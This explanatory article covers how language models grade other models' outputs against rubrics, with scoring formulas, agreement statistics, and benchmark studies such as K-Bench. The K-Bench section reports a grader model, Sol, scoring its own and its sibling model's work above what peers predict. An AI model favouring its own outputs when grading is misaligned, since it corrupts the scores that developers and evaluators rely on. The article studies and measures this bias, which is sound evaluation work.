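# Rubric-based grading of language model outputs by other language models: grader disagreement, self-preference and pass thresholds

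## How does a language model grade an answer against a rubric?

Rubric-based grading uses one language model, the grader (many papers say "judge"), to score the output of another, the generator. People who know the task write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good output should meet. The grader reads the output and decides on each criterion in turn. Each decision is called a verdict, and a fixed formula turns the verdicts into a score.

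The method spread because much of what people now ask of language models has no answer key. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a question that does have one: which material has a band gap of 0.9 electronvolts and a certain density of crystal defects? The answer is gallium nitride, and a program can check for it by matching two strings. String matching doesn't work for a request to analyse the environmental, economic and political factors behind renewable energy in Asia, because good answers run to thousands of words and differ from one another.

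Benchmarks are the most visible use of rubric-based grading. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve research agents (systems that search the web over many steps and then write a report) on 203 tasks with 4,014 criteria. Developers also use rubrics to grade how an agent behaved while doing a task. The coding-agent records collected for *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) average 49,400 tokens (words or pieces of words), and many of the criteria concern the tools the agent used and the project rules it was supposed to follow. The rubric score can also be the reward in reinforcement learning, where developers adjust a model towards outputs that earned a higher reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) covers this kind of training, and *From Holistic Evaluation to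 Structured Criteria* (2026) covers both evaluation and training.

People draw three conclusions from rubric scores: that one system is better than another, that a system does about 70% of what experts asked for, and that a system is good enough because it scored above a pass threshold. Evidence for one of these conclusions is weak evidence for the other two.

### Comparing, rating and checking

A grader can compare two outputs and name the better one, give one output an overall mark (say, from 1 to 10), or go through a rubric.

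Grading by language models first became well known through comparisons, in which the grader picks the better of two outputs. The usual reference is MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark of 80 conversation prompts. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original finding that strong models matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. That finding is now dated, and it covers only preferences between chat answers from models of that period. A comparison also only ranks the outputs, so the better one may still be poor.

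An overall mark doesn't show how the grader reached it. Peng and colleagues object that a single mark easily hides a serious error in a long report or a long series of actions. With a rubric, the grader at least records a series of verdicts that someone can check.

### Inside one grading call

LifeSearch is a useful example because Wang and colleagues print its whole grading prompt. The evaluation program fills a template with the user's question, the complete report and one criterion. The template also includes three labels for the criterion: fact or taste, requested or implied by the user, and "must have" or "nice to have". The grader must answer "true" only if the report clearly covers what the criterion requires, and must not be lenient because a report is long or well organised. It returns true or false with a reason of at most thirty words. The prompt omits the criterion's numerical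 weight, which the program applies after grading.

In one recorded case, the user wanted papers on ridge and raised-bed cultivation of winter wheat. One criterion required every listed paper to study winter wheat. The report included a paper with "spring wheat" in its title, so the grader marked that criterion as failed. The report met 11 of 15 criteria (73%) but scored 57.5%, because the four it missed carried more than 40% of the weight.

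Other verdicts are harder. Peng and colleagues give a condensed example in which an assistant had hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused and cited the rule by name. The criterion required the assistant to keep its hidden instructions out of its messages. The grader marked the criterion as met because no secret had leaked, but the human annotators correctly marked it as not met.

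Designs differ in what the grader sees and what it may answer. Sharma and colleagues show the grader each criterion's weight, offer three verdicts (satisfied, partially satisfied, not satisfied), and also ask for quotations and a confidence figure. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit whose grader may also answer "cannot assess", for instance when an attachment is missing. By default, the toolkit then leaves the criterion out of the score calculation, but a user can choose to count it as a failure, which lowers the score.

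A grader's results also depend on whether it gives its verdict before or after its explanation. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that putting the true-or-false verdict first gave the best-performing trained models in 12 of 16 settings and the most accurate verdicts in five of eight. They describe the reverse order, with a written critique first, as the common one. It makes the grader reason before it commits to a verdict, but they guess that a weak grader writes a faulty critique and then follows it. Both graders were small, with 3 and 20 billion parameters, so the finding may not carry over to a large model that reasons at length before it writes anything. LifeSearch, ResearchRubrics and Autorubric all put the verdict first.

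A grader can judge one criterion per call or the whole rubric at once. Judging the whole rubric at once uses far fewer tokens. ResearchRubrics has about 26 criteria per task, and the reports from Google's research agent average about 12,000 tokens, so grading a single report one criterion at a time means sending over 300,000 tokens, nearly all of them repeated text.

The main experiments in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) grade each criterion in a separate call to avoid the halo effect, in which a good general impression raises the marks for unrelated qualities. Edward Thorndike documented this effect in human raters in 1920. Peng and colleagues found that putting several criteria in one call to a language model saves effort but reduces accuracy. Xu and colleagues had six model graders score several qualities in one prompt and shuffled the order in which the qualities were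 listed. The order alone shifted scores detectably in 58 of 60 pairings of grader and quality, by up to 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

### From verdicts to a score

ResearchRubrics has 101 tasks, each with its own rubric, and the experts who wrote the rubrics gave every criterion a weight between −5 and +5. Negative weights belong to faults, such as a factual error or a digression, and here "satisfied" means that the fault is present. A verdict counts as 1 for satisfied, 0.5 for partially satisfied and 0 for not satisfied. The score is

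score = Σ (weight × verdict) ÷ Σ (positive weights)

The numerator sums over all criteria, and the denominator sums over only those with positive weights. A report that meets every positively weighted criterion and has none of the penalized faults scores 1, while enough faults can make the score negative. Rao and Callison-Burch clip the score to between 0 and 1, so a bad report and a much worse one can both score 0.

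This rule is compensatory, meaning that a met criterion can make up for a missed one. Sharma and colleagues call the criteria with weights of 4 and 5 mandatory, but under the formula, meeting other criteria can still make up for missing them. This becomes a problem once someone wants to set a pass threshold.

Giving partial credit changes scores considerably. When Sharma and colleagues counted "partially satisfied" as a miss, scores fell by six to eight points: Google's agent went from 67.7% to 61.5%, OpenAI's from 66.4% to 59.7% and Perplexity's from 56.6% to 48.7%. The ranking stayed the same. They also report that graders matched human verdicts much better with two options than with three (0.72 to 0.76 against 0.53 to 0.57, on a measure where 1 is a perfect match), and conclude that partial credit mostly adds ambiguity. Some of that gap is to be expected, since a third option gives graders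 more ways to disagree with humans.

A general rubric can be used for every output, whatever the task. It has a scale for each quality and a description, or anchor, for each step on the scale. In one of the set-ups that Xu and colleagues test, the grader scores stories on six qualities, including coherence, empathy and surprise. For each quality, it reads five anchors and returns a whole number from 1 to 5. A general rubric takes much less work to produce than task-specific ones. ResearchRubrics, which uses task-specific rubrics, took more than 2,800 hours of human work, and LifeSearch, which also uses them, took more than 4,500. Their criteria name what the grader should look for, such as a price, a date or a document, so the grader has less to interpret.

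Peng and colleagues chose yes-or-no criteria because a graded scale needs its own design and far more subjective calibration. Rao and Callison-Burch offer some support for this choice from 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. Their grader matched the reference label exactly 87% of the time on a yes-or-no question about factual accuracy, but only 38% to 58% of the time on four graded qualities, though it was usually within one step. They rightly don't claim that this is a general law, since the set included only one yes-or-no question.

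### An example with five criteria

In this example, a rubric has positive criteria worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 10, and one penalty of 2. Three graders read the same report.

| Criterion | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| worth 4 | met | met | met |
| worth 3 | met | met | not met |
| worth 2 | not met | met | not met |
| worth 1 | met | met | met |
| penalty of 2 | not earned | earned | not earned |
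| **Score** | **0.80** | **0.80** | **0.50** |

A and B give the same total but disagree about two of the five criteria. A finds that the report lacks something worth 2 points, while B finds nothing missing but a fault worth 2 points, so the differences cancel. A and C disagree about only one criterion, yet their scores differ by 0.30. If C had been able to give half credit on that criterion, its score would have been 0.65. The totals make C look like the outlier, even though A's verdicts are closer to C's than to B's.

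### Measuring agreement

Per cent agreement is the share of verdicts on which two graders agree, which is 60% for A and B and 80% for A and C. It overstates how consistent graders are because it includes agreement by chance. If two graders each mark 90% of criteria as met, they will agree 82% of the time even if they assign those verdicts at random.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond what chance would produce. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance, where chance depends on how often each grader marks a criterion as met. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa is 0.62 for A and C. It is 0 for A and B, because B marks everything as met and would agree with A on three of the five criteria by chance alone. Five verdicts are far too few for real use. In the data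 of Peng and colleagues, two groups of human annotators agreed on 90.4% of criteria, which gives a kappa of 0.808 because about half of the verdicts would have matched by chance. For graded scales, weighted kappa penalizes near misses less than larger disagreements.

Both statistics apply to verdicts. Spearman correlation replaces scores with ranks and measures how closely two rankings match, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The intraclass correlation uses the scores themselves, and is roughly the share of their variation that comes from real differences between the outputs rather than from differences between graders and noise. Its consistency version ignores a constant gap between graders, while its absolute-agreement version counts the gap as disagreement.

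Suppose a strict grader gives three reports 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, and a lenient one gives them 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. The Spearman correlation is 1, as is the consistency version of the intraclass correlation, but the absolute-agreement version is 0.33. The graders rank the reports identically even though their scores for each report differ by 0.20, because a ranking keeps only the order of the scores.

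Real graders differ in severity similarly. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade three research agents on 65 questions with 931 criteria. Both graders ranked Google's agent first, OpenAI's second and Grok's third, but Sonnet scored them 0.69, 0.62 and 0.58, while Flash scored them 0.81, 0.77 and 0.62. The graders agreed on 78.5% of individual verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. Their matching rankings are weak evidence of agreement, because two graders ranking three systems at random would match one time in six.

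Researchers often report only the order of the scores. *GenRubric* (2026), for example, compares machine-written rubrics with expert ones by Spearman correlation and similar measures, because the two kinds of rubric may have different score ranges. This is reasonable if the purpose is to pick the best of several responses. A ranking can also be close to the human one even when many individual verdicts are wrong. The grader that Wang and colleagues chose for LifeSearch matched human verdicts 84% of the time, yet its ranking of seven systems had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with the human ranking. Errors that affect all systems equally still shift their scores, even though they leave the ranking unchanged.

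How high or low a grader scores overall hardly matters for training. In the method that Zhang and colleagues use, the generator writes eight responses to each question, and the training signal comes from how each response's reward compares with the rest of its group. A grader that is equally severe on all eight leaves these comparisons unchanged, but if it gives all eight the same score, there is no training signal.

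### Reliability and validity

Agreement statistics mostly measure reliability, which is how far grading gives the same result when it is repeated by the same grader or another. Validity is whether the score measures what people take it to measure. The distinction comes from educational testing, and Rao and Callison-Burch repeat that field's standard warning that a measure can be reliable without being valid. In LifeSearch, Wang and colleagues ran each candidate grader three times on the same reports. Gemini 3.5 Flash with reasoning switched off was the most consistent of the eleven set-ups, giving the same verdict all three times on 99.0% of criteria, but it was also the least accurate, at 75.6%. Different graders can also agree and be wrong, since they may share a failing, such as a bias towards prose like their own.

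Even if a grader gets every verdict right, the score can mislead if the rubric leaves out what matters or also rewards something else. Sharma and colleagues found that longer reports from two of their three agents tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.28. Longer reports may contain more of what the experts asked for, or graders may favour length itself. Sharma and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, but say that only an experiment that varies length while holding content fixed could settle the question.

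## Do different grader models give the same work the same score?

Different grader models usually give the same work different scores, although they mostly agree on which systems are better. The most detailed evidence comes from *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, August 2026), which had three graders score the same 1,602 pieces of agent work.

### Three graders on the same 1,602 runs

The tasks came from K-Dense Web, an online agent for scientific work that the researchers' own company runs. The researchers drew 200 user sessions at random and kept only the first message of each, with any attached files. They dropped the 22 sessions in which at least one model refused the request, leaving 178 tasks. Nine models attempted every task once, with the same tools and without K-Dense's own additions.

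The graders were GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Grok 4.5 from xAI and Qwen3.8 Max from Alibaba. Sol and Grok were also among the nine generators. Each grader was itself an agent that read the task, the final answer and a log of everything the generator had done. It could also open the files the generator had left behind, and opened four on average. The researchers removed model and company names from this material, but they couldn't remove a model's writing style.

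Each grader used a general rubric to score eight qualities, such as scientific accuracy, communication and honesty, from 0 to 10. An 8 meant that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits. Each grader also gave an overall score, which it judged separately rather than averaging the eight. Finally, it answered yes or no to whether the user would be satisfied without any follow-up, and a yes counted the run as "fully successful".

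The graders ordered the nine generators in nearly the same way. Kendall's W, which measures how closely several rankings match on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.955. Qwen and Grok even produced identical rankings. The absolute scores were another matter, as the mean overall scores show:

| Generator | Sol as grader | Qwen as grader | Grok as grader | Sol minus the mean of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
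| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 8.20 | 8.01 | −0.21 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.40 | 8.29 | 8.15 | −1.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.17 | 7.71 | 7.49 | −0.43 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.15 | 7.81 | 7.54 | −1.53 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.15 | 7.46 | 7.26 | −1.21 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.80 | 6.59 | 6.13 | −1.56 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 3.76 | 4.52 | 4.54 | −0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.61 | 3.94 | 4.02 | −0.37 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2.42 | 2.93 | 3.00 | −0.55 |
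| **All nine** | **5.37** | **6.38** | **6.24** | **−0.94** |

The graders disagree on how many of the nine models produce work that a scientist would, on average, accept with minor edits. Qwen and Grok each score two models at that level, while Sol scores none that high, including itself. When the three graders' scores are pooled, only Sol reaches that level, with a mean of 8.04 (95% interval 7.80 to 8.23).

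W is high partly because all three graders put the same four models in the bottom four places, in the same order. Their rankings differ only among the top five, which are the models most people choosing a system would want to compare. W drops to about 0.73 when it is recalculated for those five alone.

### Who disagrees with whom

The difference in severity is clearest on the yes-or-no question of whether a run was fully successful. Sol said yes for 22.2% of runs, Grok for 42.2% and Qwen for 48.9%. All three graders agreed on 1,042 runs, rejecting 735 and accepting 307, and split on the remaining 560, or 35%.

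When two graders accepted a run and one rejected it, the one that rejected it was Sol in 311 of 335 runs. When only one grader accepted a run, it was Qwen in 152 of 225 runs and Sol in only 25. Sol accepted 356 runs, and at least one other grader accepted 331 of those. This is roughly what one would expect if the graders detected similar differences in quality but applied different pass thresholds.

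Cohen's kappa, calculated from these counts, is 0.72 for Qwen and Grok, 0.46 for Sol and Grok, and 0.37 for Sol and Qwen. Yet Sol and Qwen's overall scores for the same runs have a Spearman correlation of 0.78. A reader who saw only that correlation would think the two graders were fairly interchangeable, despite their low kappa.

A majority vote doesn't settle which graders are right. When two graders accepted a run and the third rejected it, the third was Sol 93% of the time, so the 40.1% success rate by majority vote largely reflects how strict Qwen and Grok are. If all three must accept, Sol's verdict decides the result instead. With the runs unchanged, Claude Opus 5 has a higher success rate than Sol by majority vote (75% against 71%) but a lower one by unanimous vote (23% against 56%).

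### Splitting a score into its parts

It helps to treat each mean score in the table as a sum:

score = overall mean + system quality + grader offset + grader-by-generator term + noise

System quality is how far a generator's average score over all three graders lies above or below the overall mean. The grader offset is how far a grader's average score over all nine generators lies above or below that mean. The grader-by-generator term is how much higher or lower a grader scores a particular generator than those two terms predict. Statistical models of severity, covered later under corrections, start from a similar split.

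For example, the overall mean is 6.00, and Claude Opus 5 averages 7.61 over the three graders, so its system quality is +1.61. Sol averages 5.37 over the nine generators, so its offset is −0.63. Adding the system quality and the offset to the overall mean gives a predicted score of 6.98 from Sol for Opus 5. Sol gave it 6.40, a difference of −0.58. The same steps predict that Sol will score its own work 7.41. It gave itself 7.90, a difference of +0.49.

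Across all 27 mean scores, differences between generators account for about 92% of the variation (measured in squared distances from the overall mean), grader offsets for about 6%, and grader-by-generator terms for about 2%. The generators' share depends on the range of models included. Nemotron scores below 3 and Sol about 8, and almost any grader could tell them apart. Among the top five, scores vary more with the grader than with the generator. Grader offsets account for 52% of the variation, differences between generators for 29%, and grader-by-generator terms for 18%.

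The experiment can't fully separate noise from real differences. Each generator attempted each task only once, so the scores can't distinguish a lucky run from a better system, even with three graders. Each grader also scored each run only once, so its random errors are included in the grader-by-generator term. These scoring errors are probably small in the averages. If a single score is typically off by 1.5 points at random, the mean of 178 such scores is off by only about 0.11.

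An offset is fairly harmless if people only want to compare systems, because it cancels when the same grader scores both. Brueckner and colleagues therefore compare two generators on the same task under the same grader. Sol beats Opus 5 in 64% of the comparisons that aren't ties, with an average lead of 0.42 points. But the grader-by-generator term doesn't cancel. Sol leads by 1.50 points when Sol is the grader, but trails by 0.09 under Qwen and 0.14 under Grok, so the whole average lead comes from Sol's grading of itself against its closest rival. Brueckner and colleagues say much the same and treat first place as unresolved, which seems right, since Opus 5's leads under Qwen and Grok are too small to settle it either.

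### Does the strict grader favour itself?

On the other eight generators, Sol scores 1.03 points below its fellow graders on average. On its own work, it scores only 0.21 points below them. Brueckner and colleagues turn this difference into an estimate of self-preference:

self-preference = (own score for itself − own score for others) − (peers' score for it − peers' score for others)

For Sol, this is (7.90 − 5.06) − (8.10 − 6.09), or +0.83. The subtraction inside each bracket removes the effect of grader severity, and subtracting the second bracket removes the difference in quality as measured by the peers' scores. For Grok, the result is only +0.11.

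The estimate for Sol may be too low. Work that already scores around 3 is too close to the bottom of the scale for a strict grader to take off 1.5 points, so Sol's scores for the weakest models differ little from the other graders' and make it look less strict than it usually is. A fairer comparison uses only Opus 5, Kimi K3, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, the four unrelated models that score high enough to leave room for larger deductions. Sol scores these models an average of 1.53 points lower than the other two graders do. By that standard, it gives itself about 1.3 points more than expected and gives Luna, also from OpenAI, 1.10 points more. Sol ranks Luna second of the nine models, while both other graders rank it fourth.

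None of this proves that Sol recognises its own prose. The three graders also tagged faults, and they tagged overclaiming (saying that the work is better or more certain than it is) in 6.4% of assessments of Sol's work, 9.7% of Luna's and 32.6% of Opus 5's. A grader that penalises overclaiming more heavily than the others do would favour Sol and Luna regardless of who made them. But these figures include Sol's own tags, so they aren't independent evidence for this explanation. Brueckner and colleagues say that their design can't separate a real disagreement about quality from a grader recognising work from its own model family.

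The more basic limitation is that no human scored any of the runs. Sol is the outlier among the three graders, but deciding whether it is wrong would require a comparison with experts. Sol also reported the highest average confidence, 0.92, against 0.86 for Grok and 0.83 for Qwen, so confidence doesn't help in choosing between them.

The benchmark itself also warrants caution. The researchers work for a company that offers a scientific agent, they used its traffic, and they won't release the tasks because these are users' private material. The company would benefit from a finding that standard models fall short of what scientists need. These concerns matter less for the comparison between graders, since all three graded the same runs and the researchers plan to publish the scores.

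### Graders that agree much more closely

Other studies find much better agreement than K-Bench does. *Omni-Workspace* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 380 tasks that involve searching a folder of videos, recordings, images and documents and writing a file of findings. Programs checked whatever had an exact answer, such as a file's format or a number, and Qwen3.7-Max graded the criteria that depend on meaning. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the same material.

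Pairs of graders gave the same verdict 93.2% to 95.5% of the time, with a kappa between 0.865 and 0.910. About half of the verdicts were "met", so chance agreement was not unusually high. The graders' rankings of the 18 models had Spearman correlations of at least 0.99, and all three graders agreed on the order of the top three models. The reported rank statistics correspond to graders disagreeing about the order of only two to four of the 153 possible pairs of models.

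Wang and colleagues don't compare the three graders' average scores, but the agreement figures limit how large the gap could be. If two graders disagree on 6.8% of verdicts, the shares they mark as met can differ by at most 6.8 percentage points. If all the disagreements went the same way, that gap would be large compared with the 1.15 points between the benchmark's top two models.

Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) compare ways of grading as well as graders in *Prosa*. They took 1,000 real conversations between Brazilian users and a chatbot, collected answers from 16 models, and had GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and the Brazilian model Sabiá-4 grade the answers. Each grader read a checklist and then gave a single mark from 1 to 10 in one version, and answered yes or no to every item on the checklist in the other.

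With single marks, the two graders that differed most gave the same rank to only 7 of the 16 models. With yes-or-no verdicts, this rose to 14. The average Spearman correlation rose only from 0.986 to 0.998, which shows that it can be high even when graders disagree on many ranks, if the models vary widely. With single marks, Gemini 3 Flash ranked Google's Gemini 3 Pro first, while the other two graders ranked GPT-5.2 first. With filtered verdicts, all three graders ranked every model the same.

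Malaquias Junior and colleagues removed 35% of the criteria, including those that every model passed, those that every model failed, and those that the two best models failed while the worst one passed. They used the same 16 models and the same three graders to choose what to remove and to measure the agreement afterwards. The perfect agreement on the ranking after filtering deserves some suspicion, because some of the removed criteria contradicted that ranking. The result before filtering, 14 out of 16, is more trustworthy and already supports their main point.

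They also report that filtering widened the average gap between neighbouring models by 47%, from 2.22 to 3.26 points. Most of that increase is probably a change of scale. If all the models had scored the same on the removed criteria, removing those criteria would have widened the gaps by 54% without adding any information about which model is better. All three graders agreed on 83.8% of verdicts after filtering, down from 87.6%, because filtering had removed the easiest criteria.

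*MLIRBench* (Maganti, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of agreement for a more technical task. The generators read two versions of a program in MLIR, a format that compilers use internally, and predict what each will output and whether the two behave alike. Code checks the final classification for a third of the score, and a grader scores the predicted outputs and the explanation for the rest. The researchers had both their usual grader, GPT-5.4 Mini, and GPT-4.1 grade 900 answers from nine models.

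GPT-4.1 scored all nine models higher, by 1.21 to 6.67 points out of 100. The top three kept their order, and below them only models with adjacent ranks swapped places. A third of the score doesn't depend on the grader. On the other two thirds, rescaled to 100 points, the increase was about 1.8 to 10 points. GPT-4.1 raised some models' total scores by over five points more than others, which is more than enough to reverse a close comparison. A grader that was simply more lenient would have raised them all by about the same amount.

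### What goes with high or low agreement

The studies measure agreement in different ways, so it helps to convert their figures to agreement between pairs of graders. When three graders answer yes or no and aren't unanimous, exactly one of the three pairs agrees. The graders in Prosa were unanimous on 87.6% of verdicts, so an average pair agreed on about 92%. Those in K-Bench were unanimous on 65%, so an average pair agreed on about 77%.

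| Study | What the grader decides | Agreement on order | Agreement on level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | one fact at a time, sometimes with a reference answer | Spearman of at least 0.99, 18 models | 93% to 95% of verdicts |
| Malaquias Junior and colleagues | a list of yes-or-no criteria in one call | 14 of 16 places the same | about 92% of verdicts |
| Maganti and colleagues | predicted outputs and an explanation, given the true outputs | top three the same, 9 models | second grader 1.21 to 6.67 points higher out of 100 |
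| Brueckner and colleagues | whether a scientist would be fully satisfied | Kendall's W of 0.955, 9 models | about 77% of verdicts |

Different graders give the closest scores when the criterion leaves the least to judgment. In Omni-Workspace, the grader receives one criterion and the relevant part of the submitted file. Its prompt says to accept different wording for the same fact and to answer "not satisfied" if uncertain. The second instruction probably increases agreement a lot, because graders that are uncertain about the same criterion will give the same answer. K-Bench leaves more to judgment, because the grader must predict whether a demanding scientist would need to ask for anything more.

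These studies also differ in their tasks, generators and graders, so the table can't show that the type of criterion causes the difference. K-Bench allows a comparison within one study, because the same graders scored eight qualities of the same runs. For communication, two graders differed by 0.59 points on average and were within a point of each other 91% of the time. For scientific accuracy, they differed by 1.47 points and were within a point 60% of the time. For honesty, the figures were 1.32 points and 65%. Judging clarity only requires reading the answer, but judging accuracy also requires knowledge of the science or working it out, and the graders had no reference answer to help.

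The Spearman correlation for communication and for scientific accuracy was the same, at 0.76. Two qualities can therefore have equal rank agreement while the typical gap in level is two and a half times as large for one of them. (Communication scores are mostly high, which leaves less room for large gaps, so this may exaggerate the difference somewhat.)

How well graders agree on a ranking depends mainly on how far apart the systems' scores are. The models in Omni-Workspace score between 5.6 and 65.9 out of 100, and the correlations near 0.99 are due in large part to that spread. Two versions of one model won't differ that much, so a developer comparing them can't expect graders to agree nearly as well.

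Adjusting for a constant offset also removes only part of the disagreement. Sol scored runs 1.01 points below Qwen on average, and their scores typically differed by 1.37 points, so much of the disagreement went in one direction. Qwen and Grok were almost equally severe, with Qwen scoring just 0.14 points higher on average, but their scores for the same run still typically differed by 0.60 points.

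### What moves a grader's level when the work stays the same

Even a single grader can score the same work differently when it is given the same prompt again. Maganti and colleagues graded their 900 answers three more times with GPT-5.4 Mini, and every model's average stayed within 1.15 points of its original score. Averages can hide changes in individual verdicts, however. Malaquias Junior and colleagues set the grader's randomness to zero and still found so many criteria with unstable verdicts that they added a separate filter for them. They repeated the test three times on one generator and removed every criterion whose verdict changed.

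Changing to another model from the same company has a larger effect. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 Mini are both OpenAI models, and the increase of up to 6.67 points was several times the variation between repeat runs. These models differ in size as well as age, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary update would do. Still, a company's name isn't enough to identify a grader. If a benchmark's maintainers replace a retired grader with its successor, every system's score may rise or fall even though the systems haven't changed. The maintainers can only detect this by grading some old outputs with both graders.

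A newer model isn't necessarily a stricter grader. GPT-4.1's apparent leniency may partly come from errors in following the scoring instructions. In 111 of the 738 cases where the programs ran successfully, it returned component scores that contradicted one another, and Maganti and colleagues left these cases in the comparison.

The wording and structure of a rubric can also raise or lower scores overall. In MLIRBench, the rubric normally divides the points for predicted outputs differently depending on how the program was changed. Using one fixed division instead lowered the nine models' averages by between 0.01 and 2.41 points. Filtering out criteria that every model passes also lowers all the scores, while filtering out criteria that every model fails raises them.

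A grader's severity is harder to control with written descriptions, because graders given the same description of a score may not apply it to the same work. All three graders read the K-Bench rubric, which requires scores to distinguish better work from worse and includes a warning not to cluster them at 6 and 7. Sol still gave a 6 or 7 in 26% of its scores, compared with 18% for Grok and 16% for Qwen. Qwen and Grok each gave an 8 or 9 more than half the time, compared with 37% for Sol. The graders differ most at 8, which is the threshold for acceptable work.

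The order of a prompt's contents also affects scores. Xu and colleagues shifted scores by up to 0.8 points on a five-point scale by reordering a prompt. That shift is comparable to the gap between the strictest and most lenient graders in K-Bench, which was one point on a ten-point scale.

The evidence is mixed on whether giving graders the same reference material brings their scores to the same level. Maganti and colleagues normally give their grader a short explanation, written by another model, of how the two programs differ. Removing it changed the models' averages by at most 1.02 points, about as much as grading the same work again did. But the grader still had both programs, the record of what happened when they ran, and the correct classification, so the explanation added little new information. A reference answer may still help where the grader would otherwise have nothing to check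 against, as with scientific accuracy in K-Bench.

Scores may also depend on how much of the material a grader reads. In K-Bench, Sol opened 3.65 files per run, and the two more lenient graders opened 4.12 and 4.22. Graders that open more files may find more to reward, or lenient graders may tend to open more. With only three graders, this could also be a coincidence. An easy test would be to give every grader the same files and require it to read them.

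Researchers can avoid some of these problems by reporting differences between scores. *Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) uses five graders to score, from 1 to 5, how well a model predicts the responses of people who wrote autobiographies. The main question is how much the predictions improve when the model also receives a profile of the writer. If a grader scores every answer one point too high, the measured improvement stays the same. The error would matter only if someone wanted to know whether the predictions were good in themselves, or if the grader inflated scores more for answers written with the profile than for those written without it.

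## When graders disagree, which one matches human experts?

Agreement among graders can't show which of them is right. Suppose two graders each give the correct verdict on 80% of yes-or-no criteria. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of criteria, and the verdict they share is correct 94% of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every criterion, but the shared verdict is still correct only 80% of the time. The second pair looks more reliable because it always agrees, but that agreement adds no information beyond a single grader's verdict. Telling the two pairs apart requires an outside standard, which usually means scores from human experts when no program can check the answer. K-Bench had no expert scores.

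### What a human comparison needs

The experts have to score the work independently, without knowing which model produced it or how the graders or other experts scored it. They need the same rubric and evidence as the graders, or their scores may differ only because they saw different material. Researchers also have to measure how often the experts agree with each other. A grader that agrees with an expert 80% of the time is doing badly if experts agree with each other 95% of the time, but well if they agree only 75% of the time.

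Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) took unusual care over these conditions in *Agent-ValueBench*, a benchmark that tests which of two conflicting values, such as loyalty and fairness, an AI agent favours while it carries out a task. Each task has its own rubric, which describes the behaviour that earns a 0, 1 or 2 on each item. The grader reads the record of the agent's actions and scores each item. To check the grader, the researchers had psychologists apply the same rubrics to 100 records drawn from different generators, levels of difficulty and score ranges. Under the protocol for the benchmark's human studies, the psychologists first practised on a separate batch, and they saw neither the generator's name nor the automatic scores.

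The psychologists' scores and the grader's had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 (95% interval 0.87 to 0.94). The psychologists and the grader also agreed in 92% of cases on which value the agent leaned towards, with near-ties as a third option. These are good results, but a grader that was uniformly too generous could produce the same figures. They are therefore better evidence for the benchmark's comparisons between values than for its absolute scores of how strongly an agent adheres to each value.

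### How close graders come to the experts

Li, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *MoveBench*, compared the scores themselves. Their benchmark covers sports and health coaching. Three experts independently scored 30 answers from one generator against 300 criteria, and a senior expert reviewed their disagreements to produce a reference score for each criterion. A score counted as agreeing with the reference if it was within 0.2 of it. The three experts agreed with the reference 81% to 86% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 64% and GPT-5.2 62%. (Claude's figure treats 20 criteria with no recorded result as failures to agree. Without them it is 69%.)

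The real gap between experts and graders is probably smaller than the measured one, because the experts' scores, unlike the graders', went into the reference. Where all three experts gave the same score, the senior expert had no disagreement to review, so all three would match the reference automatically. It would be fairer to compare each expert with a reference built from the other two. Li and colleagues point out that their expert figures don't measure independent agreement. All the answers came from one generator, so the data can't be used to test whether the graders would rank systems as the experts do.

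*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* covers much more material, drawing 5,003 pairs of an output and a criterion from seven public benchmarks with human labels. The graders were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from their makers' cheaper ranges. One benchmark was HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI developed with 262 physicians. On a sample of its yes-or-no criteria, Gemini matched the majority of human raters 79.6% of the time, DeepSeek 76.4% and Luna 70.4%. HealthBench's developers had refined the criteria for their own grader, which may make them easier than most for a model to apply. It is also hard to say whether 79.6% is good without knowing how often one human rater matches the others.

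A third comparison, *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), asked ten models to judge whether AI systems complied with the European Union's AI Act. A model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, each concerning one article of the Act. Three legal experts rated every excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). The ten models received the same excerpts and very similar instructions, but only the experts could consult other sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts' median rating, with a weighted kappa of 0.863, and OpenAI's o3 mini was furthest, at 0.624.

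A Google model came closest to the humans in both MoveBench and AIReg-Bench, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was best or tied for best among the three language models on seven of the nine sets of material in the larger comparison. These results don't justify choosing a grader by its maker, because a Google model generated MoveBench's questions, which may have helped Gemini there, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was the least accurate of the three on chemistry answers. The results also don't settle the dispute in K-Bench, because the larger comparison tested Luna but not Sol.

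### Too lenient or too strict?

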